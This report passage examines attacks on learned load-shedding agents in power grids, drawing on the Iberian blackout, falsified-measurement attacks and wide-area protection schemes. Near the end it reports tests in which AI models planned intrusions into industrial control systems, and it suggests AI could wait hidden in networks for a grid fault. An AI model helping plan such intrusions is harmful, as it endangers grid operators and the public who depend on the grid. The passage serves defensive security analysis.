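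The harm from a needless load cut depends on how close the generators are to disconnecting. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts in transient conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The margin was at most 5 kilovolts, or 0.0125 p.u. On a grid already at its upper limit, a needless load cut could use up that margin and start a cascade.

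Wan and colleagues' untargeted attacks barely affected voltage recovery, although they probably caused extra shedding. The Iberian blackout suggests that this result might not hold on a lightly loaded grid with high voltage, where excessive shedding could harm more than the disconnected customers. Testing this would require a simulator that includes the generators' overvoltage protection, and nobody appears to have run that test with a learned shedding agent.

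Load shedding can also worsen a shortage when customers have rooftop solar. If customers on one distribution line use 10 megawatts and their solar panels produce 12, disconnecting the line removes a net 2 megawatts of supply. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended schemes that take local generation into account, possibly by not disconnecting lines that are sending power back to the grid. It also wanted defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes.

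Both recommendations would require measurements that simple frequency relays don't use. A learned agent could combine these measurements, which is a good reason to develop one, but each additional measurement is also another input that an attacker might falsify.

### Local relays and wide-area schemes

Most conventional relays use only their own substation's measurements, so an attacker would have to interfere with many separate devices to mislead all the relays in a region. A central learned agent makes the region's control decisions in one place.

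However, local measurement doesn't guarantee a good decision. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below even the stricter 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. The protection was presumably responding to higher voltage on the transformer's other side. The panel also found overvoltage relays with thresholds below the required level and others that acted instantly when they should have waited. These devices disconnected generation that the grid needed, even though no one had falsified their measurements.

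Conventional wide-area schemes collect measurements or breaker signals from distant substations, apply rules engineers wrote in advance, and send orders to disconnect load or generation. They depend on communications as much as a central learned agent would. Hahn, Ashok and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security Testbeds*, used a laboratory grid at Iowa State University to study the physical effects of attacks that block or falsify messages. Either kind of attack could defeat a wide-area shedding scheme even if it uses no neural network.

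A wide-area scheme is therefore a fairer comparison for a learned agent than a local relay is. A scheme that acts only when voltage crosses a threshold should resist small errors better than an agent. But if a scheme sheds load whenever a particular line disconnects, one false signal about that line might trigger shedding, unless the designers required a second signal to confirm it. In that case, the learned agent could be safer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two under the same false data.

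Fixed rules are easier to test because engineers can list the conditions that trigger a scheme and check each one. They can also require confirmation where a single message has too much influence. They have no comparable list of conditions to check for a neural network with 110 inputs.

### What practitioners consider realistic

*Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (Singer et al., 2023) documents a gap between the attacks that academics study and the threats that people who work in grid security consider realistic. Research on learned load shedding is open to the same criticism. It uses a grid with 39 buses, and the strongest attacker it considers knows the agent's parameters and can rewrite all of the agent's inputs, including stored ones.

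Practitioners' judgement is also limited because their experience comes from equipment now in service. They can better judge how an intruder might gain access to a measurement than how a neural network would respond to a false one. Researchers could next ask operators which measurements an intruder could plausibly change, for how long and by how much, and then repeat the load-shedding attacks within those limits. The results might be much less alarming than Wan and colleagues' figures, but they would be far more useful to a utility deciding whether to install an agent.

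### Official guidance and funded research

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a given use justifies them, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and safeguards in place.

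It is hard for operators to oversee a controller that may finish acting before they notice the fault. They would have to set limits on the agent's actions beforehand, decide when it may operate, and make sure that relays take over if it is switched off. They could also review every activation afterwards, but none of this would let a person catch a false measurement during the emergency.

In August 2026, the University of Arkansas announced that its computer scientist Qinghua Li would receive $750,000 from the US Department of Energy for tools that find and defend against attacks on grid AI, although the university described the project as not yet "officially awarded". Brookhaven National Laboratory and Southern Methodist University are partners.

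Li's team plans to examine whole chains of connected models, whereas most existing research examines one model at a time. This approach would suit load shedding. In Justin and Paternain's design, for instance, a classifier decides whether the agent has shed enough load, so false data could cause harm through either network. Testing the agent alone would miss an attack that made the classifier stop the shedding early.

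Studies from Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech have shown that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems, according to *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Zonouz argues for designing a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or is compromised. For load shedding, that view favours keeping relays as a backup over trying to make the agent impossible to fool.

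These efforts are recent and cover grid AI in general. Neither announcement mentions load shedding, and the Arkansas project has yet to produce results.

### AI tools that plan intrusions

Every attack in the load-shedding experiments assumes that the attacker can already change the agent's measurements. AI may be making that access easier to gain. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts.

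The other results varied widely. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the strongest American one in 5.2%. The frontier models may have refused some requests, so their scores may understate what they can do. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check this.

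The tests included 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. But the models received information about their potential targets and had to plan an attack but not carry it out. Frenos sells security products, so it has an interest in the threat appearing serious. On the other hand, its researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised their scores.

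To attack a load-shedding agent, an intruder with a good plan for entering an industrial network would still have to obtain the agent or train a substitute, and then replace the agent's measurements every 0.1 seconds during an emergency. AI-assisted intrusion is a more immediate danger to the breakers and control systems already in service, which an intruder could operate directly.

A recovery-targeted attack does serious harm only during a fault severe enough to require load shedding, and a given part of the grid may go years without one. A human team would have to stay hidden in the network all that time. Thomas told reporters that AI could map industrial systems quietly without the time constraints that human hackers face. The same persistence would help an attacker wait for such a fault, and this might be the most important way AI could help with this attack.
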